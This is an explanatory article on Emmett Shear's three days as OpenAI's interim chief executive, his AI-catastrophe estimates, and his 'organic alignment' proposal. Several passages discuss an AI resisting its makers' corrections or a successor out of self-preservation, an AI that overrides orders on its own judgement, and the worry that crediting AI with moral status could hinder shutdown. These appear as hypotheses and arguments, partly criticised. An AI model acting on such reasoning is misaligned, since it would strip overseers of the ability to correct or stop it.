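# Emmett Shear on the OpenAI board crisis, AI catastrophe and organic alignment

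## Shear's three days as head of OpenAI

Emmett Shear co-founded the video-streaming site Twitch and ran OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, for about three days in November 2023. He now heads Softmax, a company that studies how agents come to share goals. His public work since his time at OpenAI has mostly been about AI alignment, which means getting an AI system's goals to agree with someone's goals. Shear insists that anyone who uses the term must say whose goals they mean.

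Shear's background is in start-ups, not AI research. Henshall (2023), in *Who Is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's New CEO?*, reports that he went from Yale to the first class of Y Combinator, an investment programme for new companies. There he and his childhood friend Justin Kan built a calendar application, and they later sold the business to eBay for $250,000. In 2006 they and two partners strapped a camera to Kan's head and streamed his life around the clock as Justin.tv. Kan gave up after eight months, but the founders turned the site into a general platform for live video and in 2011 spun off its gaming side as TwitchTV. Amazon bought Twitch for $970 million in 2014, and Shear stayed as chief executive until March 2023. He had also been a part-time partner at Y Combinator since 2011, so he was there while Sam Altman, whom he would replace at OpenAI, was its president.

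### The board and the five days

OpenAI's board did not answer to shareholders, so a majority of the directors could dismiss Altman, the chief executive, without asking any investor. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm with capped returns to raise money, and the nonprofit's directors kept control of that arm. Under the company's charter, their "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and they were to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits everyone. Most of them were independent and held no equity. Henshall notes that OpenAI's website advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

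On Thursday 16 November 2023, four of OpenAI's directors signed a document that ended Sam Altman's employment, according to The Verge (2026). They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The next day OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would be interim chief executive. The directors also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman, and he resigned from the company within hours. According to the New York Times account in Deccan Herald's *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out* (2023), Microsoft heard the news one minute before the public did, and other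 investors learned it from social media.

Murati, who had become interim chief executive when the board fired Altman, spent the weekend trying to rehire him and Brockman. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, played a central part in the talks, which failed. On the night of Sunday 19 November, Sutskever told staff that Altman would not return and that Shear would take over, Fortune (2023) reported. In a memo, the four directors defended the firing as "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI".

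Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft. On Monday 20 November more than 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and reinstated both men. The share of signatories later passed 90 percent, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Murati signed the letter, as did Sutskever, who had helped carry out the firing and now wrote that he deeply regretted his part in it. Late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced Altman's return under a new board chaired by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce. The other members were the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only holdover from the old board. By Wednesday 22 November Shear had changed his X profile to "Interim ex-CEO of OpenAI", according to *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman's replacement* (Chloe Taylor,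 2023).

### The statement of 20 November

Shear's main public act in the job was a long post on X, which he finished at about 1 a.m. California time on the Monday. He had taken the job after a few hours' reflection, and had since spoken with the board, some major partners and some employees. In the post, carried in Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023), he wrote that the board that had just appointed him had handled the process and communications around the removal "very badly", and that this had "seriously damaged our trust".

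Shear set himself a 30-day plan. He would hire an independent investigator to write a full report on the process that led to the firing. He would talk to as many employees, partners, investors and customers as he could and share the main points. He would also rebuild the management team after the departures so that it could deliver for customers. Depending on what he learned, he would make further changes, "up to and including pushing strongly for significant governance changes if necessary". The investigation was a bold proposal because it would examine the conduct of the board that had hired him. It is also the only part of the plan that was clearly taken up after he left. The new board commissioned an outside review in December, but OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, not the full report he had planned.

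The postscript drew more attention than the plan. In it, Shear wrote that he was "not crazy enough to take this job" unless the board supported commercialising OpenAI's models. The line seems meant to reassure staff and customers. Shear had publicly favoured slowing AI development, and they could easily have suspected that the directors had picked him to do that. If Shear described the directors' position correctly, they were not trying to stop OpenAI from selling its products when they fired Altman.

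In the same postscript he said he had checked the board's reasons before accepting. "The board did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety," he wrote, and he called their reasoning "completely different from that". He was answering a rumour that Altman and the board disagreed about commercialisation, AI safety and the speed of development. Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe* recounts that Bloomberg had cited an unnamed source for the claim.

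Some readers inferred from the word "specific" that safety had played some part in the removal. Shear was choosing his words under pressure, they reasoned, and was presumably saying as much as he was free to say. If the removal had nothing to do with safety, he could have said so, but he made a weaker claim. One reader went further and guessed at a safety worry shared by OpenAI's superalignment team, a group working on the control of very capable AI, most of whose members had not signed the staff letter at first.

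Others thought this reading too clever, since Shear was tired and in a hurry, and people in that state add unnecessary words. A sceptic also argued that the board had communicated too clumsily all week for anyone to assume careful drafting, but conceded that this objection failed because Shear had written the sentence himself. On the plain reading, "any specific disagreement on safety" means an identifiable dispute, such as one over a particular model or release, of the kind the press had been reporting. Shear denied that there was one and added that the real reasons were different.

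The plain reading of Shear's statement is the better one, though his wording does leave a gap. A careful speaker who makes a weaker claim than he might have signals that he can't make the stronger one, either because it is false or because he doesn't know whether it is true. Shear had been in touch with the board for less than a day, and he could have satisfied himself that no particular safety dispute had set off the firing without knowing every reason the four directors had. The suspicious reading assumes he knew more than he could say, but the reports of the following day suggest he knew less than that reading requires.

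### Later evidence on why the board acted

People with better access than Shear gave much the same answer. During the crisis Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the board had not acted because of malfeasance or anything related to the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He attributed the decision to a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Toner, who had voted for the removal and had no motive to make it look petty, told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that it was about a lack of trust, not AI safety (Fortune, 2023).

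The most systematic inquiry into the firing was by the law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the former board. According to the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024, they found that the firing resulted from a loss of trust between the directors and Altman, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. They also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but in haste, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

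This closely fits Shear's sentence and goes further, since the lawyers ruled out concerns about product safety in general, not only a specific dispute. But the summary is limited as evidence. The committee that oversaw the review consisted of Bret Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) notes that OpenAI did not publish the report itself. Shivon Zilis, a former director, later testified that she was troubled most by her impression that the firm had not told the public what really happened. She was a witness for Elon Musk, OpenAI's co-founder and by then its opponent in court, so her complaint should also be discounted somewhat.

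The other participants testified in Musk's lawsuit, which came to trial in spring 2026. Toner said that the process began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns, and that a "pattern of behavior" involving "honesty and candor", rather than any single act, led to the firing, according to the courtroom coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). She had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She said this did not surprise her because she was used to the board being poorly informed, and she had concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee him. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Sutskever had set out his case in a 52-page memo and testified that he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year. Murati complained that Altman would say one thing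 to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

Some colleagues thought Altman had been less than honest about safety, but none of these witnesses described a quarrel over whether a model was too dangerous to build. Murati testified that Altman had told her GPT-4 Turbo, a version of OpenAI's main model at the time, did not need to go before the company's deployment safety board, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, lists something Altman told the directors about safety approvals in winter 2022 among the causes of their distrust. The news report *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes a deployment of GPT-4 in India as one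 of the red flags behind the firing. McCauley testified that doubts were growing about whether the board had any meaningful oversight of the for-profit arm at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher" for AI safety, according to Piedmont Exedra.

The directors fired Altman because they no longer believed what he told them, including some of what he said about safety procedures they were supposed to supervise. They did not fire him for wanting to move faster than they did. Readers who focused on the word "specific" were therefore right that safety was involved, though not in the way they supposed. Shear's denial of a specific safety disagreement holds up well, but his phrase "completely different" was a little too strong.

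Altman disputes the charge of dishonesty. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that he testified there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board". KTVU's *Live updates* reports that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The verdict does not settle whether Altman was dishonest, because those claims were about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its founding purpose, and the court did not have to decide why four directors had lost confidence in him.

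Shear appears in the trial record mostly as a surprise choice. Text messages between Murati and Altman from that weekend refer to him as the "rando Twitch guy" about to replace Altman. But Murati's testimony supports his harshest judgement. She said the board had not followed a process anyone could trust, and that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

### What Shear had checked, and how he remembers the job

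Shear wrote early on Monday that he had checked the board's reasoning. But by Tuesday BNN Bloomberg (2023) was reporting, citing people familiar with the matter, that he had been "left in the dark" and did not plan to stay if the board could not explain clearly, in writing, why it had fired Altman. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* describes a stricter demand than an explanation, reporting that he threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence of wrongdoing. Both reports rely on what others said about him.

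The two accounts can both be true. Shear could have written Monday's statement after simply asking the directors whether a safety dispute lay behind the firing and being told no, but he needed specifics, preferably in writing, to persuade hundreds of employees that the firing was justified. The directors had been giving staff and investors generalities about candour and trust, and Shear probably got much the same. His promise of an investigator also suggests this, since he would have had less use for one if he already knew the full story. Still, "I checked on the reasoning" implied that he knew more than he probably did. His denial was a second-hand report of what the directors had told him, and it would be weak evidence about their motives without the later testimony that makes it credible.

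If he did threaten to leave, the threat also helps to explain how the crisis ended. The directors had already lost most of the staff, and they now risked losing a third chief executive in less than a week. When Altman's return was announced, Shear wrote that he was "deeply pleased by this result" after about 72 very intense hours of work, and that this was the path that "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved". He did not say how it maximised safety. The obvious argument is that most of the staff would otherwise have moved to Microsoft, where the nonprofit board would have had no say over their work. In *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* (Altman and Taylor), Altman thanked Shear for a "key and constructive role" and for his evident dedication to AI safety.

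In a 2025 interview on the a16z Show, republished as The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures*, Shear described the job as narrower than his 30-day plan had made it sound. When the host asked what OpenAI would have become if he had stayed, Shear said he would have quit. He had told the board when he took the post that "you have me for max 90 days", and he saw his task as finding the person whose leadership would have the best net effect. "It turned out that that was Sam again," he said. The 90-day limit is his own recollection. It is compatible with his interim title and one-month plan, but he did not mention it in his 2023 statement, where he promised to do everything in his power to protect the company "and grow it further". He said he did not want to stay because OpenAI was set on building a great tool, and although he was glad for someone to do that, he did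 not need to do it himself.

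## His estimate of AI catastrophe and his case for slowing down

Five months before OpenAI's board hired him, Shear said that his P(doom), the probability he assigns to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, was "between 5 and 50" percent. Reporters reported the remark when he took the job. It comes from The Logan Bartlett Show's *EP 69* (2023), a 16 June interview mostly about building Twitch, with about twenty minutes on the dangers of AI late in the conversation.

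Such numbers are hard to compare. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, ranks Shear between the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman in its *List of p(doom) values*. But the group warns that people define doom differently and often leave out a time horizon. Shear's range, as reporters quoted it, also lacks one.

### The argument behind the number

Shear generally favored technology. NDTV quotes him as saying that "upsides usually outweigh downsides, and every technology can be misused". He thought AI was an exception because it could eventually improve itself. In 2023 people still had to improve it, but he thought that as it got better it would solve more kinds of problem, including in time "all of the things you would need to design artificial intelligence". AI could then build better AI, and the result might be far more intelligent than any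 person.

He called intelligence of that kind "an intrinsically dangerous thing because intelligence is power", as quoted in Fox Business' *What to know about OpenAI's new interim CEO Emmett Shear*. He argued that humans dominate the planet almost entirely because they are smarter than other animals, so something smarter than humans could overpower human civilisation. He thought the loss could go beyond extinction, and Gizmodo quotes him on "the potential destruction of all value in the light cone". The light cone is the part of the universe that anything starting from Earth could ever affect.

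People who reject this conclusion usually reject one of the steps leading to it, and Shear grouped them by step in Mercury's December 2023 interview, *Emmett Shear on AI’s culture wars*. Some don't believe that current methods lead to general intelligence. Others expect human-level AI but think that further gains get harder faster than added intelligence helps, so that going from an IQ of 100 to 300 would be exponentially harder than going from 50 to 100. Shear answered that nobody had ever tried and that he saw no obvious reason to expect the problem to get harder or easier, which leaves runaway improvement possible but doesn't show that it is likely.

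The argument also depends on a premise about goals, since a powerful system that wished people well would not be a catastrophe. The premise, called the orthogonality thesis, is that a system can be extremely intelligent and still pursue something its makers do not want. Shear accepted that this could happen but didn't think it had to. He pointed out that people killed many whales and then came to protect them, and he imagined that something much smarter than us could come to protect us too.

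The most prominent advocate of the whole argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who founded the discussion site LessWrong. Shear had followed him for years, and Yudkowsky once named a minor character in his Harry Potter fan fiction after Shear as a birthday gift. "I buy the chain and the logic," Shear said of Yudkowsky's case for doom, according to 404 Media's *New OpenAI CEO Was a Character in a Harry Potter Fanfic*. But he was less certain of doom than Yudkowsky. Shear said Yudkowsky thought "we're all doomed for sure", while Shear's own estimates went no higher than 50%.

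### What a range of 5 to 50 percent implies

Shear called the range his "bid-ask spread", the market term for the gap between the most any buyer will pay and the least any seller will accept. Someone with his spread would bet on doom at a price below 5 percent, bet against it above 50 percent, and refuse to bet in between. In Mercury's *If AI were up to Emmett Shear* (2023), the second half of the December interview, he said he did not believe in point estimates for probabilities.

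Shear gave a range of 5 to 50 percent, not a single number, and its midpoint depends on the method used. The arithmetic midpoint is 27.5 percent. Another method uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Five percent is odds of 1 to 19, and 50 percent is odds of 1 to 1. The midpoint in log-odds is the geometric mean of the two, 1 to √19, or about 1 to 4.4, which is a probability of about 19 percent. On this scale, moving from 5 to 19 percent takes evidence as strong as moving from 19 to 50 percent.

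Some decisions don't require choosing a single number between 5 and 50 percent. If slowing AI development would cut the risk by a tenth, then with eight billion people alive it would prevent 40 million expected deaths at a 5 percent risk and 400 million at 50 percent. Shear's case for urgency holds at the low figure. He compared AI to "a universe-destroying bomb" and said it was not something to figure out later. The range matters more in deciding how much progress to give up, because the answer can differ tenfold between 5 and 50 percent. The assumed one-tenth reduction matters just as much, because no P(doom) would justify slowing down if doing so did not reduce the risk.

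The ends of the range are also imprecise. In December 2023 the Mercury interviewer asked how likely it was that, once self-improving AI had passed a certain threshold, the world would be locked into misaligned AI. Shear said it depended a lot on how we got there and gave a range of 1 to 50 percent. The question assumed that such AI had already arrived, so if misaligned AI is the main route to catastrophe, his answer should have been at least as high as his overall estimate. Instead the lower end fell from 5 percent to 1 percent. He may have become less worried in those six months, but more likely the numbers are rough impressions, and the midpoints deserve little weight.

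### Slowing, pausing and when to do it

In his 2023 posts on X, Shear argued for a large slowdown but not a halt. In September, according to VICE's *‘I’m a Doomer’*, he said that if the current speed was 10, a pause would mean 0, and "we should aim for a 1-2 instead". At that rate, a year's progress would take five to ten years.

In August Shear called himself a doomer who was otherwise close to effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. He made an exception for the attempt to build human-level AI, which he called "a pit trap with spikes" on the way to progress. In June he had praised Meta for not building cutting-edge models, calling it in many ways the only company that took AI safety truly seriously. On 18 November, the day before his appointment at OpenAI, he posted a chart that defined a doomer as someone who wants to "slow down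 capabilities research", meaning work that makes AI more powerful.

A month later he told Mercury that he was "not that into slowing down right now". He had run OpenAI between the two statements and promised to keep commercialising its models, but the reason he gave was that he did not think human-level AI was close. His 90 percent confidence interval for general AI ran from four to 40 years, and he thought people overestimated how much ChatGPT actually reasoned. He thought the pause should come "right around when you're getting close to human-level intelligence", because only then could engineers experiment with the best tools and learn how such minds work. He also hoped the AI itself would help, arguing that a human-level system with any sense of self-preservation would object to a superintelligent successor that might wipe it out too.

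This is a change from September, when he wanted to slow development immediately, and the later plan is harder to carry out. A pause near the threshold works only if people recognise the threshold in time, and Shear's estimate of when it would arrive spanned a factor of ten. In the same interview he said that whoever first built human-level AI would be very hard to catch, since they could set a hundred thousand trained researchers to work in parallel. A company would therefore have to stop when it had the most to lose by stopping. An AI with survival as a goal might also resist its makers' corrections as well as its own replacement. An early slowdown avoids the timing problem, but it delays useful products and, in Shear's view, engineers would learn little from it about the systems that matter.

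### Four cases for a very powerful AI

In 2025 Shear was questioning what companies were building more than how fast they built it. He distinguishes a tool, which only serves its user's goals, from a being, which has a self, goals and experiences of its own. He debated Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, on the a16z Show, in an episode that The Cognitive Revolution republished. Shear argued that an AI at least as smart as a person will end up as one of four things, and that only the last ends well: a tool nobody controls, a tool somebody controls, a being that is not aligned with people, or a being that cares about them.

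Hardly anyone disputes the danger of an uncontrolled tool with great power over the world, or of a powerful being whose goals conflict with ours, and Shear spent little time on either. His distinctive claim is that a controlled tool also ends badly, although most companies would consider such a tool a success.

His reason is that control gives one person's wishes enormous force, and "humans' wishes are not stable" at that level of power. He compared the user to the sorcerer's apprentice, who gets exactly what he asked for. In ordinary life, he argued, power and wisdom tend to grow together, and power over others depends on their cooperation. A mad king can do harm until people stop listening to him or someone assassinates him. A superhuman tool removes that check because its owner no longer needs anyone's cooperation. Shear drew a parallel with atomic bombs, which are also tools, and nobody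 would hand them out to everyone.

In *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, a Complex Systems conversation with the writer Patrick McKenzie recorded in July 2025, Shear applied the argument to whoever controls the AI. He said that if every user controls it, some will ask for sarin gas or biological weapons. If a company or a government does, it can build rules into machines that everyone depends on. His example was the Stasi, the East German secret police, which needed too many people for surveillance to work efficiently, a limit that human-level AI would remove. He concluded that control was "horrible and dystopic" and the absence of control "wildly dangerous", so the solution was to stop making such systems tools.

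A being that cares would have what Shear called an "automatic limiter". It might do what someone asked, but it would refuse to do something terrible. He compared it to a good soldier, who follows orders because he cares about his country and would choose the country over his orders if they conflicted. Shear conceded that this kind of alignment is "way harder" than steering a tool, but said it is sustainable "at least in theory".

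Shear's argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that a controlled tool would be dangerous to the claim that it would end in disaster. His comparison with nuclear weapons supports a narrower conclusion than he draws. States have held such weapons for about eighty years without giving them to everyone and, so far, without ending civilisation. That record is frightening, but it suggests that institutions can sometimes hold power that no individual is wise enough to use. Shear partly allowed for this when he said that if people did build such a tool, society as a whole should hold and guard it, though he thought some tools were too powerful even for that.

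A limiter doesn't obviously require a self, either. Companies already train chatbots to refuse requests for help with weapons, and a better version might stop the worst uses while remaining a tool. Shear would answer that whoever writes the rules is in control, and that written rules fail when circumstances change. He likes the example of a work-to-rule strike, in which employees bring a company to a standstill by doing exactly what their instructions require. This is a good objection to relying on rules alone, but a refusal to make sarin is worth having even if it is sometimes wrong in unforeseen situations. Shear himself wants companies to keep improving their control of limited tools.

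### Where he agrees and disagrees with Yudkowsky

When the host of the a16z Show asked why Yudkowsky was wrong, Shear began, "I mean, he's not." He said that if companies build a superhumanly intelligent tool and try to steer it, "everyone will die". He added that everyone should read Yudkowsky's book to understand why. He thought Yudkowsky had focused on the case where people lose control of the system's goals and paid less attention to the case where they keep control.

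Taken literally, this statement implies a much higher risk than his earlier range of 5 to 50 percent. If a steered superhuman tool means certain death, P(doom) is at least as high as the chance that someone builds one, and Shear believes the leading companies are trying. He could keep that range only if he thought they would probably fail or change course. But he was speaking loosely in an interview and gave no new number there.

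In 2023 Shear thought human-level AI was substantially farther off than Yudkowsky did. He also disagreed with Yudkowsky about method. He described Yudkowsky as a philosopher and mathematician who wants to find the correct solution in advance, and himself as an engineer who builds a small thing that works and then a bigger one, as with bridges. Yet he granted that the dynamics change unpredictably once a system becomes superintelligent. That concession largely supports Yudkowsky's position, because lessons from smaller systems help only if the larger ones obey the same principles. Shear answered that if anyone ever gets it right, they will do so by learning general lessons from systems close to human level.

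By 2025 Shear and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly over whether people can build an AI that they know cares about them. Shear said his impression from talking to Yudkowsky was that Yudkowsky accepts in theory that this would work but considers the project crazy, with no chance of success. He added that Yudkowsky "actually could be right about" the chance of success. So the two men agree about which future is deadly, and Shear is more optimistic largely because of a research programme that he admits could fail.

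### Does general intelligence make a being?

Shear also has a moral objection to control. He argues that a person whom others steer, and who cannot steer them back, is a slave, while treating a machine the same way is ordinary tool use. His objection therefore applies to an advanced AI only if it is a being rather than a tool. In the debate with Krier, he said, "You can't be an AGI and not be a being." He reasoned that a general intelligence must exercise judgement and think for itself, and that anything that does so is a thinking thing.

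Krier saw no contradiction in an AI with general intelligence, or even a superintelligence, remaining a tool. He regarded these systems as extensions of human agency and called it "almost a category error" to picture them as separate creatures we must learn to live with. He thought an AI could have long-term goals and act much as people do without deserving the same treatment. When a model outputs the words "I'm hungry", he pointed out, they don't have the implications they would have if a person said them. He was sceptical of computational functionalism, the view that running the right computation is enough for a mind, whatever hardware it runs on.

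Shear would judge whether an AI is a person by its behaviour. He would begin to treat it as one if it acted like a person on the surface, kept doing so when he probed it, and continued over a long period in every way that matters to him in dealing with people. He said he has close friends he knows only through text, and he infers in the same way that they are real. If he came to care for the AI, he would take that as evidence too, but he would stop believing it was a person if someone showed him that an algorithm had tricked him. Krier objected that caring about a thing because one already cares about it is circular. He also argued that imitation is not enough, and said he would want to look inside something to know that it is a duck.

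The two disagreed less here than it seemed, because Shear counts a system's internal workings as behaviour. He too would want to look inside, to see whether the system contains a model of itself or resembles a big lookup table. To outline what he would look for, he borrowed from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. On this theory, if a system has to act to keep existing, an observer can describe it as holding beliefs and can infer those beliefs from the states it keeps returning to.

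Shear builds layers of self-monitoring on top of this. A system with one layer registers that it is hot. With a model of that model, it can register that it is too hot. A further layer tracks whether things are getting better or worse, and Shear locates pleasure and pain there. He thinks a system with these layers would be at least like an animal, and he would give it some moral weight. The pattern then repeats at a larger scale. The system shifts over time between broad conditions, which he compares to feelings. If it also monitors how it moves among them, it has something like thought. He counted six layers in all. If he found them all, he would seriously consider the system a thinking being somewhat like a human, but he was sure that no large language model had them.

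Shear's proposal has the merit of specifying what evidence would count, whereas Krier, when pressed, could not name an observation that would change his mind, though he said he was open to one. But Shear did not explain why extra layers of monitoring should produce feeling. An ordinary industrial controller tracks an error and how fast the error is growing, and engineers can add a term for how that rate is changing, yet few people would conclude that the controller suffers. Shear might reply that the controller has no model of itself, but then the self-model is what matters, and the number of layers matters less than he suggests.

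They also disagreed about what to do while uncertain. Shear said that anyone who denies moral respect to an apparent person should treat whether they are wrong as a "burning question", because the result could be a moral disaster. Krier answered that false positives and false negatives both have downsides, and that he could not extend moral status to everything he was unable to rule out. He did not list the downsides, but an obvious one is that people who wrongly credit a system with a right to continue may hesitate to shut it down or correct it when safety requires it. Shear's warning is fair, but granting moral status isn't necessarily the cautious choice.

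Later in the debate Shear weakened his own premise. He said that "you can make a super powerful tool" without the layers that matter for pleasure and pain. This fits his claim about general intelligence only if a system can be superhumanly powerful without being general. His safety argument stands either way, since two of its four cases are tools. His charge of slavery rests on the premise, and is much less secure than the safety argument.

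### What he would have governments do

Shear told McKenzie on Complex Systems that he thought alignment was almost entirely an engineering problem rather than a matter for regulators, but he would accept one law. It would cap how powerful anyone can make AI tools and forbid makers from embedding centralised systems of control in them. He said this "buys us some time".

Without central control, nothing in the tool stops a user with bad intentions, so the cap on its power would have to be low enough that such a user could do little harm. Shear expected tools to exceed human power in almost every domain soon, so the cap would begin to restrict them early. He didn't say how to measure power or who would enforce the limit. The law would also restrict other AI companies' products more than the beings that Softmax hopes to grow.

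In September 2023 he wanted to slow all work on human-level AI, whereas the cap would stop one kind of AI at a fixed level and leave the other kind free to develop. His view on giving up the technology has hardly changed. In December 2023 he said that people should not abandon it and that he thought they could not. In the 2025 debate he called not building such AI "totally unrealistic and silly" and associated the idea with the campaigners for a pause.

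His reason in 2023 was that people will not give up computers, and that sooner or later someone would find self-improving AI on a laptop, with nobody checking the work. The same reasoning counts against his cap, because if anyone with a computer could eventually get around a ban on building powerful AI, they could also get around a limit on the power of tools. The cap could still delay them while the most advanced work needs expensive computing, and Shear claimed only that it would buy time. But a pause could delay them in the same way, so he needs another reason to call the cap realistic and a pause silly.

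## What organic alignment means and whether the argument holds

Shear proposes organic alignment as an alternative to controlling AI. In organic alignment, agents depend on each other and keep learning to share the goal of their group's flourishing. *Align to flourish*, Softmax's mission statement, gives animal bodies, packs, families and guilds as examples. It contrasts organic alignment with hierarchical alignment, in which an AI obeys a person or a set of rules above it.

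### Aligned to what, and for how long

Shear demands that people who call an AI "aligned" say whose goals they mean, because he thinks the word needs an object. On Complex Systems he compared it to "connected", which also makes no sense without one, and pointed out that an AI can't be aligned with two people who want opposite things. In his debate with Krier on The Cognitive Revolution, he said that people who promise "an aligned AI" usually mean one that shares its makers' goals, and he doubted that this was a public good.

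He also thinks the work of alignment never ends. Members of a family stay aligned by "constantly re-knitting the fabric that keeps the family going", and if they stop, the family goes away. Cells also keep adjusting, for instance when the body needs more red blood cells. Shear applies this to morality, arguing that people once thought slavery was acceptable and then learned that it wasn't. A good agent, in his view, has to be able to make such discoveries, and an AI with a finished rulebook could not. Krier shared his distrust of fixed values but preferred to think of liberal democracy, where people with different values clash and coexist. He was unsure what the idea would look like in an AI system.

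Shear's remarks on morality are in tension. In the conversation with McKenzie, he criticised people who believe there is one correct moral system for an AI to align with. In the debate with Krier, he took "a very strong moral realist position", on which morality exists and people really do learn it. But if a morality holds for everyone, an AI anywhere could be aligned to it. The two views are compatible only if moral truth exists but nobody ever has the final version of it, which is probably what he means.

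### Care and the attractor basin

Shear argues that goals and values come from something more basic that he calls care, a weighting of the states of the world by how much they matter to an agent. He cares a lot about his son, so he pays close attention to the states his son could be in. Shear noted that people also care in this sense about their enemies, whom they wish harm, and he allowed that we might want an AI to like us as well. This concession matters more than he suggested, because an AI that gives people a high weight will watch them closely but could still harm them. Safety therefore has to come from the AI liking people, and he says much less about that.

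Shear guessed that animals learn to care about states that correlate with survival and reproduction, and that a trained AI would learn to care about states that correlate with reward. If he is right, an AI will care about people only to the extent that their states affected its reward in training. One critic of Softmax asked whether its agents would adopt cooperative values deeply or only because cooperation benefits them, and Shear's theory makes that question harder to answer.

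Shear explains how alignment lasts using the idea of an attractor basin, the set of states from which a system returns to the same pattern after a disturbance. For example, a marble nudged in a bowl rolls back to the bottom. Shear wants an agent to go further by modeling itself and its group, sensing how close it is to falling out of the group, and acting to stay in. He adds that an agent that depends on a group will automatically want the group to flourish. This last claim needs more support, because a farmer depends on a herd and wants it to thrive but still sends the animals to slaughter.

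Shear would measure influence to find out whether an agent belongs to a group. Softmax sponsored work by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel on causal emergence, an attempt to measure how much each level of a system contributes to what the system does. A person, for example, might act partly as an animal that likes sugar, partly as a family member and partly as a citizen. Shear counts the parts as belonging to the whole when the parts and the whole keep changing each other's behaviour. But two armies at war also keep changing each other's behaviour, so mutual influence can't be enough for alignment.

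Shear distinguishes three grades of alignment. A cell is aligned with its body but doesn't know it. A dog knows it belongs to a pack and seems happy about it, but doesn't ask whether this is the right pack. People do ask, and they join, leave and compare groups. Shear thinks this ability to coordinate, more than technology, let humans take over the planet. He wants AI to reach at least the human grade, because an AI will belong to many groups whose interests conflict and whose alliances change. Softmax's first target is lower, an AI creature that cares about its pack as a dog does, and he said even that would be an incredible achievement.

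The human grade has a drawback, since an agent that can choose its groups can also choose to leave them. Shear accepts this. He told McKenzie, "People don't always stay in the attractor, which is why you need police."

### Many local AIs

Because no single goal unites humanity, Shear doesn't want one universal AI. He imagines hundreds of millions or billions of them, each growing up among particular people and learning from the results of its own actions. Nobody deals directly with humanity as a whole, so an AI would be aligned with it only through successively larger groups, from a family to a neighbourhood to a city and outwards. It would have to keep learning, because families and countries change. Shear thinks all learning systems age, so he expects that each AI would need successors. In July 2025 he said that a conversation with the chatbot Claude was already local in a sense, but it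 ended after at most 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) and the next one began with no memory.

The plan also spreads the risk, since other AIs could respond when one went wrong. But communities can have bad goals. McKenzie had asked what should happen when a member of Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant group, wants an AI's help to make sarin. Under Shear's plan, Hezbollah could raise its own AI, which would care about the group. The AI's ties to wider circles are supposed to restrain it, but people often put their own group first when loyalties conflict, and an AI that learned alignment from them could do the same.

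plex and Audrey, in a conversation posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argue about a similar scheme. Audrey, who had met Shear in Kyoto, proposes local AI stewards that each care only about their own community. Communities would settle their conflicts one level up, in the manner of the self-governing groups that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied. plex, who knew Shear's work only in outline, doubts that a powerful steward would stay local, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more influence. plex also worries that steps which look good in each place could add up to something very bad for the whole.

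### The case against hierarchy

Softmax argues that control works only until the rules or the people in charge turn out to be mistaken. The company thinks this becomes more likely as the AI gets smarter, so control becomes less reliable as the need for it grows.

An owner's orders don't get worse as an AI becomes more capable, but the AI will more often notice mistakes its owner has missed, and it will do more damage if it carries out a mistaken order. Blind obedience is therefore a bad plan, but this isn't enough to favour organic alignment, because the AI can be wrong too and a hierarchy lets people overrule it.

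Softmax's argument also assumes that the people in charge cannot improve. In scalable oversight, researchers use AI systems to help people check the work of stronger ones, so supervision could get better as AI does. Softmax presents constant adaptation as an advantage of organic alignment, but a critic pointed out that scalable oversight adapts too. Shear could respond with his separate claim that controllable tools are also dangerous, since better oversight still leaves a fallible person in charge, but the argument would then depend mostly on that claim.

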